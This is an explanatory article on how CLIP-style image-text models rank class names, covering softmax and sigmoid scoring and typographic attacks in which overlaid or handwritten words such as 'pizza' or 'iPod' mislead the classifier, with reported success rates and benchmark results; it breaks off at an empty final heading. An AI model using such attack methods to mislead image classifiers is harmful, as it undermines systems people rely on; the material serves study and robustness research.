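# What a CLIP-style model's lower-ranked predictions reveal about what it reads in an image

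## How a CLIP-style model ranks class names for an image

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training, is a neural network that compares images with text. OpenAI released it in 2021. Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers), and its text encoder turns a word or sentence into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both encoders until an image and its caption get similar vectors. Other laboratories have since built many models with the same design, and "CLIP-style model" refers to any of them, including the original.

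These models are commonly used for zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into classes without training on labelled examples of those classes. The user lists the candidate class names, called the label set, and the model scores each name against the image. The scores rank the whole label set for that image, though most users keep only the top name.

The lower-ranked names on that list can be useful when the top one is wrong. Suppose the model ranks "pizza" first for a photograph of a coffee mug, followed by "restaurant" and "menu". "Pizza" alone would be puzzling, but the three names together are a reason to check the mug for a pizzeria's logo. Whether to trust such a hint depends on where the scores come from and what the percentages beside them mean.

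### Training on images and captions

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In each training step, the encoders turn the images and captions in a batch of N pairs into vectors. The program scales every vector to length one, then measures the similarity of each image to each caption by taking the dot product of their vectors, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. These similarities form an N × N table, with the N true pairs on the diagonal and the N² − N mismatched pairs in the other cells. Training is contrastive, meaning that it raises the similarities of the true pairs and lowers those of the mismatched pairs.

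The loss function, which training reduces, measures how poorly the model matches each image to its caption among the N captions in the batch. Softmax turns the similarities in the image's row into N probabilities that sum to one, and the loss for that image is the negative logarithm of the correct caption's probability. The same calculation is applied to each column to match captions to images, and the final loss averages the results from the two directions. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one correct caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

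This procedure does not refer to objects or classes. The model can lower its loss by using any visible property that helps separate the right caption from the others, such as the shape of an animal, the kind of background or a word on a sign. The procedure also treats every other caption in the batch as unrelated to the image, so two beach photographs in one batch count as mismatches for each other's captions, even if either caption would suit both. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) describe this assumption as noisy and imperfect in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*.

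### From class names to text vectors

In zero-shot classification, class names take the place of captions. A bare name such as "dog" makes a poor caption because the text that accompanies images on the internet is seldom a single word. Users therefore put the name into a prompt template, such as "A photo of a {label}.", before encoding it. With that template, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. They gained another 3.5 points by averaging the vectors from 80 different templates. The *Zero-Shot Classification* documentation for OpenCLIP, an open-source implementation of CLIP, lists some of the 80: "a bad photo of a {}", "a sculpture of a {}", "graffiti of a {}".

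OpenCLIP's code encodes each filled-in template, scales each vector to length one, averages the vectors of a class, and then scales the average back to length one. If m is the average before this final scaling and v is the image vector, the similarity between the image and the class is (v·m)/|m|. This is the mean of the image's similarities with the individual sentences, divided by the length of m, which is at most one and shrinks as the sentences' vectors spread apart. Two people who use the same model and class names can get different orders for the same image if their templates differ, so anyone interpreting a ranked list needs to know the templates as well as the labels.

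From here to the ranked list the steps are as follows.

1. The user chooses the label set and one or more templates.
2. The text encoder produces one vector of length one for each label. These vectors do not depend on the image, so the program can compute them once and keep them.
3. The image encoder produces one vector of length one for the image.
4. The program takes the dot product of the image vector with each label's vector. This gives a similarity for each label.
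5. It multiplies the similarities by a fixed number, the scale, and applies softmax to get percentages.
6. It sorts the labels.

Sammani and Deligiannis (2024), in *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge*, describe zero-shot classification as a retrieval task in which the model picks the class nearest to the image. They add that the text encoder in effect produces the weights of an image classifier. An ordinary classifier learns its weights from labelled pictures, whereas these come from the wording of the class names, so a name with two senses can itself cause errors.

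### From similarities to percentages

Write c_i for the similarity between the image and label i, and s for the scale. The probability of label i is

p_i = exp(s·c_i) / Σ_j exp(s·c_j)

where the sum runs over all labels in the label set. The scale is one of the numbers that the model learns in training. In OpenAI's CLIP it is about 100. The README file of OpenAI's *CLIP* repository describes the model's outputs as cosine similarities "times 100", and *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives the same factor. Some authors prefer to divide by a "temperature", which is simply 1/s: *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) has a temperature of 0.01. The round number has a mundane explanation. Radford and colleagues started the scale at 1/0.07, or about 14, and did not let it rise above 100, because larger values made training unstable. The steepness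 of CLIP's percentages thus owes something to a ceiling that its developers set for engineering reasons.

The formula becomes simpler when one compares two labels. Dividing p_i by p_j removes the sum, since it is the same for both, and leaves exp(s·c_i)/exp(s·c_j). Taking the natural logarithm gives

ln(p_i/p_j) = s(c_i − c_j)

The left side is the log-odds of the two labels, and c_i − c_j is their score gap. At a scale of 100, a score gap of 0.01 makes the higher-scoring label e (about 2.7) times as probable as the other, a gap of 0.02 makes it 7.4 times as probable, and a gap of 0.05 about 148 times.

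To illustrate how much the scale matters, suppose an image has similarities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.23 with the labels "lemon", "lime" and "tennis ball".

| Label (invented) | Similarity | Probability at s = 100 | Probability at s = 1 | At s = 100, without "lemon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lemon | 0.27 | 86.7% | 34.0% | – |
| lime | 0.25 | 11.7% | 33.3% | 88.1% |
| tennis ball | 0.23 | 1.6% | 32.7% | 11.9% |

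The answer looks confident with a scale of 100, but the same three similarities give something close to a three-way tie with a scale of 1. The order is identical in both columns because multiplying all the similarities by the same positive number cannot change which is larger. A confident answer can therefore come from a very small difference in similarity, here 0.02 on a measure that in theory runs from −1 to 1.

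In practice, the similarity spans a much narrower range. *CLIPScore* (2021), which proposed using CLIP's similarity to test how well a caption fits an image, found no negative values in the four collections of images and captions it examined. A footnote in that paper puts the usual range at "roughly zero to roughly .4". *Faster Diffusion* (2023), a paper on speeding up image generators, quotes this footnote and gives about 0.3 as a typical value in papers that report the similarity without rescaling. A similarity of 0.27 therefore does not indicate a poor match. The range may be narrow partly because image vectors and text vectors lie in separate regions of the space, a finding from earlier research that Sammani and Deligiannis take as given. A gap of 0.02 is still small in this range, but less negligible than it looks.

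Real output follows the same pattern. OpenAI's README includes code that compares one image from CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures, with the names of all 100 classes in the set. The five highest-ranked labels are snake (65.31%), turtle (12.29%), sweet pepper (3.83%), lizard (1.88%) and crocodile (1.75%). The code uses a scale of 100, so dividing the log-odds between two labels by 100 gives the gap between their scores. Snake leads turtle by about 0.017, and the whole top five fits within about 0.036. Sweet pepper, the only label of the five that isn't a reptile, leads lizard by about 0.007, a difference that a change of template might well reverse. According to the README, the exact numbers may vary slightly with the computer.

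The percentages don't measure how often the model is right. A label with 86.7% would be correct in 86.7% of such cases only if someone had adjusted the scale to make it so. The standard adjustment, temperature scaling, picks the temperature that best fits a set of labelled validation images and doesn't change the predicted label. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* points out that such labelled images are missing when a model has to adapt to each test image as it arrives. Many zero-shot users lack them too, since the method's appeal is that it needs no labels. The scale they inherit comes from a different task, picking one caption out of tens of thousands rather than one class name out of ten or a thousand.

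### Deleting a label, and lists on which nothing fits

The log-odds of two labels depend only on their own similarities. Each label's text vector comes from its own name and templates, so removing a label from the set leaves the other labels' similarities unchanged and only shrinks the sum in the denominator. In the invented example, lime is 7.4 times as probable as tennis ball, and deleting "lemon" raises both probabilities but keeps that ratio. Economists who study choice call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It also holds in OpenAI's CIFAR-100 list, where removing "snake" would raise turtle from 12.29% to about 35.4% and sweet pepper from 3.83% to about 11.0%, and turtle would still be 3.2 times as probable as sweet pepper.

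Readers of a ranked list can compare the score gap between two labels across label sets, as long as the model, the image and the templates stay the same. They can't compare percentages this way, because a label's percentage changes with the label set.

The formula also makes the probabilities sum to one whatever the image shows, so some label must come first even if none of them fits. The shortest example in the README compares an image with three texts and gets 99.28% for "a diagram", 0.42% for "a dog" and 0.30% for "a cat". Without "a diagram", the ratio between the other two would stay the same, so their probabilities would rise to about 58% for "a dog" and 42% for "a cat", even though the image would be no more like a dog than before.

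Softmax also discards the overall level of the similarities. Subtracting 0.04 from each value in the invented example gives 0.23, 0.21 and 0.19, but the percentages stay at 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. An image that matches all the labels badly can therefore produce the same percentages as one that matches them well.

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, measured how serious this is. They ran the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet through six models twice, once with all 1,000 labels and once without each image's correct label. In the second run every model got all 50,000 images wrong, because no right answer was available and the models had no way to abstain. The models' scores only weakly separated these forced errors from correct answers. CLIP gave 31,023 correct answers with the full label set, so correct answers made up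 38% of the pool when combined with the 50,000 forced errors. A threshold on the softmax probability low enough to keep 95% of the correct answers raised their share to just 46.2%. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of the accepted answers correct rejected all but 3.4% of the correct ones.

Raw similarity keeps the overall level that softmax discards, but it was a worse guide to whether any label on the list fits the image. When the criterion was the top label's similarity, the corresponding figures for CLIP were 42.5% and 0.1%. Miller and colleagues infer that a label's standing relative to the other labels is more informative than its similarity alone. A plausible reason is that some images have higher similarities than others with almost any text, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. The result gives some support to reading a ranked list by the gaps between its labels' similarities.

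### Models with a sigmoid loss

Not every CLIP-style model uses softmax in training. SigLIP, which Zhai and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, replaces the multiple-choice question with a long series of yes-or-no questions. For each image and each caption in the batch, the model has to decide whether the two belong together, without reference to any other caption. The score for a label is

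q_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s·c_i + b)))

which is the sigmoid function of the scaled similarity plus a bias b. The model learns both s and b. Zhai and colleagues started training with a scale of 10 and a bias of −10, so that a pair with a similarity of zero began with a probability of about 0.005%. The low starting point reflects the make-up of a batch, in which nearly all possible pairs are mismatches. Their motive for the new loss was mostly computational: the sigmoid loss needs less memory, and it gave better results than softmax at batch sizes below about 16,000.

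For ranked lists, the main difference is that the scores need not sum to one, so several labels can score high for one image, or none. An example in *SigLIP*, the model's documentation on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, compares a photograph with "a photo of 2 cats" and "a photo of 2 dogs" and prints 31.9% for the cats. A softmax over two labels would give one of them at least 50%. The successor, SigLIP 2, works the same way. The sample code in timm's *Model card for ViT-gopt-16-SigLIP2-384* scores a picture of beignets against "a dog", "a cat", "a donut" and "a beignet", and the formula allows both pastry labels to score high.

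With a scale of 100 and an invented bias of −26, the invented similarities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.23 give sigmoid scores of 73.1%, 26.9% and 4.7%, which add up to more than 100%. For the weaker match, with similarities of 0.23, 0.21 and 0.19, the scores fall to 4.7%, 0.7% and 0.1%. A user can tell from these low scores that nothing on the list fits well, which they could not see from the softmax percentages.

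*BiCLIP* (2026) notes that people who classify images with SigLIP still typically apply a softmax to its scores. The bias then appears in every term of the fraction and cancels, so the result has the same form as CLIP's formula and loses the same information about the overall level of the scores. A percentage reported for a SigLIP model is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows whether a softmax or a sigmoid produced it, although the order of the labels is the same either way.

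The other is empirical. Miller and colleagues included SigLIP among the six models they tested, using its sigmoid scores. Correct answers made up 43% of SigLIP's pool, and a score threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers raised their share to 52.1%. The sigmoid allows all labels to score low, but in this test many wrong labels scored as high as correct ones.

### Top-1 and top-5 accuracy

Benchmarks reduce the ranked lists for thousands of images to one or two numbers. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label comes first, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose correct label is among the first five. Both use only the order of the labels, so neither depends on the scale.

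Radford and colleagues' best model reached a zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet of 76.2% top-1 and 95% top-5. Its top-1 accuracy matched that of the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on 1.28 million labelled images. The correct label therefore ranked second to fifth for nearly 19% of the images, or about four in five of those the model got wrong. Newer models have higher top-1 accuracy, with OpenCLIP listing 85.0% for a SigLIP 2 model and 85.4% for Meta's PE-Core-bigG.

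Top-5 accuracy is a lenient measure, especially when the list of labels is short. Random guessing would score 0.5% with ImageNet's 1,000 labels and 100% with a list of five. Top-5 accuracy also ignores the gaps between scores, so a correct label in fourth place counts the same whether its score is 0.002 or 0.1 below the highest.

### How a linear probe differs

Many papers on CLIP-style models also report results from a linear probe, which are easy to confuse with zero-shot results. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's image vectors with labelled examples, without using the text encoder. The example in OpenAI's README encodes the labelled CIFAR-100 training images with the image encoder, fits a logistic regression to the resulting vectors and tests it on new images.

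Zero-shot classification and a linear probe both score each class by computing a weighted sum of the numbers in the image vector. Zero-shot classification takes the weights from the text vector of the class name, while a linear probe learns the weights that best separate the labelled examples. On ImageNet, a linear probe on CLIP's best model reached 85.4% accuracy, against 76.2% for zero-shot classification. The image vectors must therefore contain information about the classes that zero-shot classification does not use.

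A linear probe also ranks classes, but its classes are fixed once training ends, so a user cannot add one by typing its name. The probe's calculation doesn't use class names, so an odd label's high rank must come from the image vector or the labelled examples rather than the wording of the label.

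## How words written in the image show up in the ranked list

The image encoder of a CLIP-style model responds to objects and to embedded text, which is any writing visible in the image, such as a sign, logo, watermark or handwritten note. When the text suggests one class and the pictured object belongs to another, the class suggested by the text often ranks first, followed by a mixture of labels related to the text or the object. For a photograph of a dog with "pizza" written across it, "pizza" might appear above a mix of other foods and dog breeds.

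When the model makes an ordinary visual mistake, such as ranking the wrong breed first for a photograph of a dog, similar breeds usually follow, because the features that favoured the wrong breed also favour its look-alikes. A list that mixes two unrelated families, such as dog breeds and foods, suggests that the image contains evidence for two different things. But a photograph of a dog beside a real pizza could produce much the same list as one of a dog beside the word "pizza", so a user who finds this pattern still has to check the image for text.

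The best-documented examples date from the months after CLIP's release in 2021. Researchers made them with one or a few early models and picked many of them by hand. The examples show how words in an image can affect the ranked list, but not how often this happens. Larger benchmarks have since measured the frequency.

### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues looked for the source of this behaviour inside CLIP's image encoder. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer of the network computes from an image, and it "responds" to an image when that number is high. For neurons in the last convolutional layer, close to the final image vector, the team collected the images that gave the highest values. They also rendered English words as pictures and recorded which words had the strongest effect.

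Many neurons, which Goh and colleagues call multimodal neurons, responded to one concept in several forms. One responded strongly to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Another responded to the colour yellow and the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". The concepts assigned to neurons are human interpretations, and the team could find one for 76% of a sample of 50 neurons.

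The text encoder never receives the image, so only the image encoder can detect words written in it. A linear probe trained on the image encoder's features can therefore respond to those words too.

Goh and colleagues encoded pictures of single words, subtracted the average encoding of many words, and looked for each word's nearest neighbours. The neighbours of "xbox" included "Nintendo", "Playstation" and "Console", but also "Box" and "Lightbox". Those of "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis". A written word can therefore bring up labels that resemble it in meaning or only in spelling. Some neurons seem to track spelling directly. One that detects the ending "-ing" generally responds more strongly when fewer letters would have to change to produce that ending.

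The models could also connect some foreign words with their meanings, including "Merci", "Danke" and the Indonesian "Selamat". The team found no such case in a non-Latin script. Japanese or Arabic writing activated neurons associated with the region where it is used. With models like these, a bakery sign written in Japanese would be more likely to bring up labels connected with Japan than with bread.

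### A Chihuahua labelled "pizza"

A typographic attack adds a misleading word to an image so that the model predicts what the word names. To attack many images, Goh and colleagues wrote a program that overlays text in a fixed font at the same eight positions on every photograph. One example is an ImageNet photograph of a Chihuahua, shown with and without the word "pizza".

The article lists the nine highest-ranked labels for each version. If a label is missing from a list, its percentage can't be higher than the ninth label's, so the table gives that figure as an upper limit. The last column shows what each percentage would be if the user deleted "pizza" from the label set. It is calculated by dividing the original percentage by 0.163, the combined probability of all the other labels.

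| Label | Plain photograph | With "pizza" overlaid | Overlaid, without the label "pizza" |
|---|---|---|---|
| pizza | at most 1.9% | 83.7% | – |
| pretzel | at most 1.9% | 2.0% | 12.3% |
| Chihuahua | 17.5% | 1.5% | 9.2% |
| broccoli | at most 1.9% | 1.2% | 7.4% |
| hot dog | at most 1.9% | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| Boston Terrier | at most 1.9% | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| French Bulldog | 7.3% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| spatula | at most 1.9% | 0.4% | 2.5% |
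| Italian Greyhound | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Miniature Pinscher | 14.3% | at most 0.3% | at most 1.8% |
| Griffon Bruxellois | 5.7% | at most 0.3% | at most 1.8% |

With the overlaid word, pizza is about 56 times as probable as Chihuahua, so the log-odds of pizza over Chihuahua are ln(83.7/1.5), or about 4.0. In the plain photograph, Chihuahua is at least nine times as probable as pizza, so the log-odds are −2.2 or lower. The overlaid word therefore raised the log-odds by at least 6.2.

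The word "pizza" raised the class it names and also some related classes, including pretzel, broccoli and spatula. The list also contains dog breeds, namely Chihuahua, Boston Terrier, French Bulldog and Italian Greyhound. Deleting "pizza" from the label set would not recover the right answer, because pretzel would then come first.

The order within the dog family is less dependable. Unlike deleting a label, adding an overlay changes the image vector, so any ratio can shift. Chihuahua was 2.4 times as probable as French Bulldog before the overlay and about 3 times afterwards. Its ratio to Italian Greyhound went from 4.4 to about 5, which could be due to rounding. Miniature Pinscher nearly tied with Chihuahua in the plain photograph, but with the overlay it is at least four times less probable. Griffon Bruxellois also dropped out of the list, while Boston Terrier, absent from the first list,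 moved ahead of French Bulldog. The letters cover parts of the dog and may have hidden details that favoured some breeds, but two lists are too few to confirm that.

"Hot dog" could belong to either family, since it is a food with "dog" in its name. The percentages alone don't settle which. The overlay raised hot dog's probability relative to Chihuahua's at least threefold, which would fit the food family, but it did the same for Boston Terrier, which has no connection with pizza. It helps to know which kind of classifier produced the percentages.

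### Zero-shot classification or a linear probe

Chelsea Voss, who investigated the typographic attacks for Goh and colleagues, tested them on both zero-shot classification and linear probes. The percentages in the Chihuahua example most likely come from a linear probe, because the example illustrates the same automated setup as the article's table of success rates, which gives results for linear probes.

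If the result came from a linear probe, the log-odds of 4.0 can't be converted into a score gap, because a linear probe doesn't compute similarities between image and label. In zero-shot classification with a scale of 100, dividing the log-odds by the scale would give a gap of 0.04.

How to interpret "hot dog" also depends on the type of classifier. In a linear probe, the "dog" in the name could matter only indirectly, for example if some of the training photographs showed a stand with "hot dog" painted on it. The label is therefore more likely to appear because hot dogs and pizza are both foods. A zero-shot classifier encodes the name, and the word "dog" might raise its similarity to any photograph of a dog. In that case, "hot dog" at the same rank would be weaker evidence that the model had read "pizza".

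Similarly, if the lists come from a linear probe, pretzel and broccoli can't have risen because of a resemblance between their names and the word "pizza". In that case, the overlay must have moved the image vector closer to those of food photographs, as one would expect from neurons that respond to both a food and its name.

### A meerkat labelled "iPod", and the success rates

The article also shows a meerkat with "iPod" overlaid eight times. The list begins with iPod at 95.5%, followed by weasel (0.5%), remote control (0.4%), hamster (0.4%), meerkat (0.2%) and mongoose (0.1%). The log-odds of iPod over meerkat are about 6.2, but could be from 5.9 to 6.5 because the 0.2% is rounded. The layout of the text matches the automated setup, so this list probably comes from a linear probe too.

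The iPod label leaves only 4.5% for the other 999 ImageNet labels, an average of 0.0045% each, so meerkat's small percentage is still about 44 times the average. Four of the five alternatives are small mammals. Someone who hadn't seen the photograph could use them to guess the kind of animal but not the species, since weasel and hamster both rank above the correct label. We can't tell whether the overlay caused that order without a list for the plain photograph. Remote control is the only alternative related to the iPod, so only one label here is evidence for a second family.

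Goh and colleagues measured how often such attacks work on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. The model classified 74.2% of these images correctly without an overlay. They counted an attack as successful if the model ranked the target class first with the overlay but not without it. These are four of the results, all for linear probes.

| Overlaid text | Target class | Success rate | Pixels changed |
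|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% | 7.59% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% | 8.33% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% | 8.44% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% | 6.99% |

None of these texts is the full name of its target class, and "meow" and "$$$" share no words with their class names. A user who suspects that the model is reading text can therefore look in the image for any writing associated with the top label, including symbols and prices. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the research for a general audience, traces the piggy-bank result to a "finance" neuron that responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs.

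The most successful attack reached 97%, but the researchers had chosen their texts to be effective. They found some by looking for neurons sensitive to particular words, and others, including "pizza" and "iPod", by searching all the ImageNet class names for short ones that worked well as attacks. An ordinary word on a shop sign could therefore have much less effect.

Counting only the target class does have an advantage, because an overlay can cause an error just by covering part of the object, without the model reading anything. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), a follow-up that placed its text in the same way and attacked zero-shot classification with OpenCLIP, uses separate success rates. One counts every image whose top label is no longer correct. The other, which is a better measure of reading, counts only images whose top label matches the written word.

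Goh and colleagues also stuck handwritten labels on real objects. In their best-known example, the model classified a Granny Smith apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod. Researchers disagree about what this implies for the model's recognition of the apple.

### Spelling, size and partial names

A word in a real photograph may be misspelt, tiny or only part of a class name. In *Reading Isn't Believing*, Noever and Noever (2021) tested many such variations on CLIP, using the 1,000 ImageNet classes as labels, and ran the same pictures through ResNeXt, an image-only classifier, for comparison. They made their examples by hand and usually report only the top label and its percentage, so each result is best treated as a single observation.

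The model labelled an apple with the word "bee" on it as a bee, with more than 98% confidence. When the word was "beetle", which isn't an ImageNet class by itself, the top label was again bee. Noever and Noever describe this as a near match. The match could be in meaning, since both are insects, or in spelling, since "beetle" begins with "bee". ImageNet contains several kinds of beetle, including ground beetle and dung beetle, and a model that had read the whole word might be expected to rank one of those first. This favours the spelling explanation, but one picture isn't enough evidence to settle the question.

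Misspellings had inconsistent effects. When "Granny" was changed to "Grannie", the picture determined the top label, but on a picture of a golf ball even misspelt words overrode the object. In one case, black letters changed the label but red letters didn't. A user therefore can't tell from a word's spelling or legibility alone whether the model read it.

CLIP gave the label "web site" to the word "web" drawn with spider-web decorations. Noever and Noever take this as a literal reading of the partial name. A simpler explanation may be that "web site" is a common label for any picture that consists mostly of lettering, since CLIP also gave it to the word "maze" in a font so elaborate that it resembled a maze. If so, "web site" as the top label indicates that the image contains text but doesn't reliably show which word the model has read.

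Partial names could also leave the answer unchanged. On a picture of a purse, the names of other kinds of bag, such as "sleeping bag" and "punching bag", overrode the object, but "bag" alone did not, because it also describes a purse.

Larger text generally affected CLIP's predictions more. On a photograph of a Model T Ford, a small "bike" lowered CLIP's confidence without changing the top label, while "mountain bike" and "oxcart" in larger letters changed the label. Size may not explain all of the difference, because the wording also changed and the later words were exact class names. In another example, writing "meat loaf" on an empty crossword puzzle made meat loaf the top label, but when other words filled the background, "meat loaf" had to be much larger than those words to do the same. So in a street scene with a dozen signs, the most prominent sign is the first one to check.

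The conflict Noever and Noever observed between the shapes of objects and the shapes of letters takes place within CLIP's image encoder. The text transformer handles only the class names, so their results can't support their conclusion that it dominates the image network.

### Words that agree with the picture

Text in an image can influence a prediction without leaving two families of labels in the ranked list. In *Pixels still beat text*, Fort (2021) handwrote the names of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and pasted images of these labels onto the test pictures. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the plain pictures was 87.37%. With the correct name on each picture, it classified all 10,000 correctly, even though the labels covered part of each picture.

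The stickers corrected all 1,263 errors. In one example, CLIP had ranked bird first for a picture of a frog, and a sticker reading "FROG" moved frog to the top. The resulting list has the right answer first and nothing odd below it, because the word and the object have the same related labels. The two-family pattern can therefore expose reading only where the word and the object disagree, and a model that seems to recognise a product may be reading its packaging.

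The families can also become impossible to tell apart when the label set is narrow. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP a version of the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. People slow down and make more mistakes, and CLIP had a very high error rate. The test was zero-shot and used the template "my favorite word, written in the color _____", which refers fairly explicitly to the ink colour. Every label was a colour, so no label further down the list could be identified as related to the word rather than to the ink.

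### Traces of a word lower in the list

A word in an image may raise the rank of the class it names even if it doesn't make that class the top prediction. Fort looked for this effect in a picture of a bird whose "DEER" sticker had made deer the top label. He interfered with the sticker's effect using a pixel-level adversarial attack, which changes many pixels by amounts too small to notice, each in the direction that most favours a chosen class.

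When Fort's attack could change the whole picture, it made automobile the top label at 98%. When he left the sticker untouched and changed only the rest of the picture, automobile still reached 96%. His experiments were zero-shot, so these percentages convert to gaps in similarity score. At CLIP's usual scale of 100, a label with 98% leads every other label by at least 0.039, and one with 96% leads by at least 0.032.

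Changes confined to the sticker had less effect and often left the top label unchanged. In one of these cases, deer kept a small probability, which Fort took as a sign that the model could still read the word. In another, which he considered typical, an attack towards ship raised the probability of ship without putting it first, and also raised the probability of bird, the actual animal. He suggested that the attack partly damaged the model's ability to read the sticker, so the picture regained some influence.

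This account is plausible, but a small remaining probability is weak evidence by itself. Softmax gives every label some probability, and deer might have had as much without any sticker. Fort's next experiment added a comparison without the sticker. He moved the altered "DEER" sticker onto new pictures. The true class of each picture still came first, but deer and automobile both had slightly higher probabilities than in the same picture without the sticker.

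Even that increase could have occurred because the sticker hid part of the object, which can lower the similarity of the correct label and so raise the percentages of all the others. Comparing deer with an uninvolved label such as horse would remove this effect. If the sticker raised the log-odds of deer over horse, it favoured deer in particular, but if both percentages rose in proportion, the covered pixels would be enough to explain the change.

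## How strongly models rely on written words, and why

Measuring how far a model relies on a written word requires changing the word and leaving the rest of the picture alone. The stickers and overlays described so far also hid part of the object, and most were tested on only a few early models. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems by testing 99 CLIP-style models on matched versions of more than a thousand photographs.

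### One scene in three versions

The SCAM dataset has 1,162 photographs, which nine contributors took with different smartphones in homes, shops and around traffic. Each shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word or short phrase handwritten on it, such as "taxi" beside a clock. The dataset includes 660 different object names and 206 different written words.

Every photograph has two edited copies. In the first, the team painted over the writing in the note's colour, leaving the note blank. In the second, they put the same word back digitally, in a printed font and the original ink colour.

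A photograph and its blank copy show the same object, background, lighting and note, so a change in the model's answer must come from the writing. Both notes hide the same amount of the scene, so hidden pixels can't explain the change, although they could in Fort's sticker experiments. The painted patch might look slightly unnatural, but most models classified the blank copies almost perfectly, so the patch seems to have little effect on accuracy.

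The label set for each image contains only two names, the object and the written word, and the model is right if it ranks the object first. Across the 99 models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points when the handwritten word was visible and 36 points when the printed word was. The models differ widely, as this selection from the results of Westerhoff and colleagues shows.

| Model | Training data | Blank note | Handwritten word | Printed word |
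|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-14 | OpenAI's own collection | 99.14% | 40.14% | 26.61% |
| ViT-L-14 | LAION-2B | 99.05% | 62.53% | 48.23% |
| ViT-B-16 SigLIP | WebLI | 99.22% | 81.40% | 75.45% |
| ViT-B-16 | CommonPool, large | 98.02% | 88.72% | 81.65% |
| ViT-B-16 | CommonPool, large, filtered with CLIP | 98.54% | 71.15% | 62.53% |
| ViT-B-32 | CommonPool, small | 74.68% | 74.25% | 73.99% |

ViT stands for vision transformer, an image encoder that cuts a picture into square patches. The letter after "ViT" gives the model's size, and the number gives the width of each patch in pixels.

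Guessing would score 50% in this test, so OpenAI's ViT-L-14, at 40.14%, chose the written word more often than the object. Thirteen models with comparatively little training data lost less than one point or gained slightly. Without them, the average drop would be about 30 points. These 13 also made the most mistakes on the blank notes, so they are poor models that don't read the words, and their robustness is not a good reason to choose them.

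The printed and handwritten versions mostly fool a model on the same images. Among models with over 90% accuracy on the blank notes, the handwritten word fooled the model on 359 images on average, and the printed word also fooled it on 341 of those. The printed word fooled it on another 154. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital text is a reliable stand-in for real handwriting. This is true for identifying which images are at risk, but for CLIP-style models the size of the effect differs by ten points, so success rates for digital overlays probably overstate the effect of handwritten notes.

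### What a test with two labels leaves out

In the paper's illustration, a clock with the word "taxi" beside it gets 12.4% for "clock" and 87.6% for "taxi". The log-odds of taxi over clock are ln(87.6/12.4), or about 1.96. If the model uses a scale of 100, the two labels' scores differ by only about 0.02.

That gap would stay the same in a longer label set, but the test doesn't show where the other labels would rank. "Bus" and "car" might come next, which would suggest that the written word also raised the scores of related labels. "Alarm clock" and "watch" might come next instead. "Sticky note" might even outrank both of the labels tested, making the model's top answer neither the object nor the word. SCAM measures only how often a written word outranks the object. Since the images are public, anyone could extend the ranking by scoring them against all the object names and written words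 in the dataset at once.

The two-label test also makes pictures with blank notes easy to classify. For a picture of a clock, a model only has to score "clock" above "taxi", so 99% accuracy here doesn't mean it would pick "clock" from a thousand names.

### Differences between models

The two ViT-L-14 models in the table have the same architecture, but the one trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-text pairs, scores 22 points higher when the handwritten word is present. OpenAI's original models did worse than others at every size, and model size did not noticeably correlate with the drop.

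CommonPool, another public collection, allows a closer comparison because researchers have trained the same model on differently filtered versions of it. One filter keeps only the pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L-14 scores as highly similar. Training on these pairs lowered a ViT-B-16's accuracy on handwritten words from 88.72% to 71.15%, and a ViT-L-14's from 74.68% to 57.62%. Two other filters, which select pairs whose captions or images resemble ImageNet classes, left the ViT-B-16 slightly above 90%, so filtering alone doesn't explain the drop. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that a filter based on a susceptible model passes the susceptibility on to models trained on the filtered data.

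The evidence on architecture is weaker. OpenAI's vision transformers averaged 43.63% on the handwritten notes, and its ResNets, an older kind of image encoder, averaged 35.76%. But most of that difference comes from one model, the ViT-B-32, which scored 60.81%. The other three transformers averaged 37.9%. SigLIP models scored 75.80%, against 69.04% for CLIP models trained on the same data, but this compares only two models of each kind. The high score of the ViT-B-16 SigLIP in the table could be due as much to its training data as to its sigmoid loss.

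Patch size has a more consistent effect. ViT-B-32 and ViT-B-16 differ mainly in patch width, and the full results cover both for six training sets. ViT-B-16, which has the smaller patches, did 5.5 to 21 points worse with the handwritten word for every training set except LAION-400M. This may be because smaller patches preserve more of the shape of small letters.

Averaged over all models, accuracy also fell steadily as the note took up more of the picture, which agrees with what Noever and Noever saw in single examples. Someone who suspects that a word caused a wrong label can therefore check which data the model was trained on and how much of the picture the writing fills before examining the ranked list.

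### Captions that repeat the words in the picture

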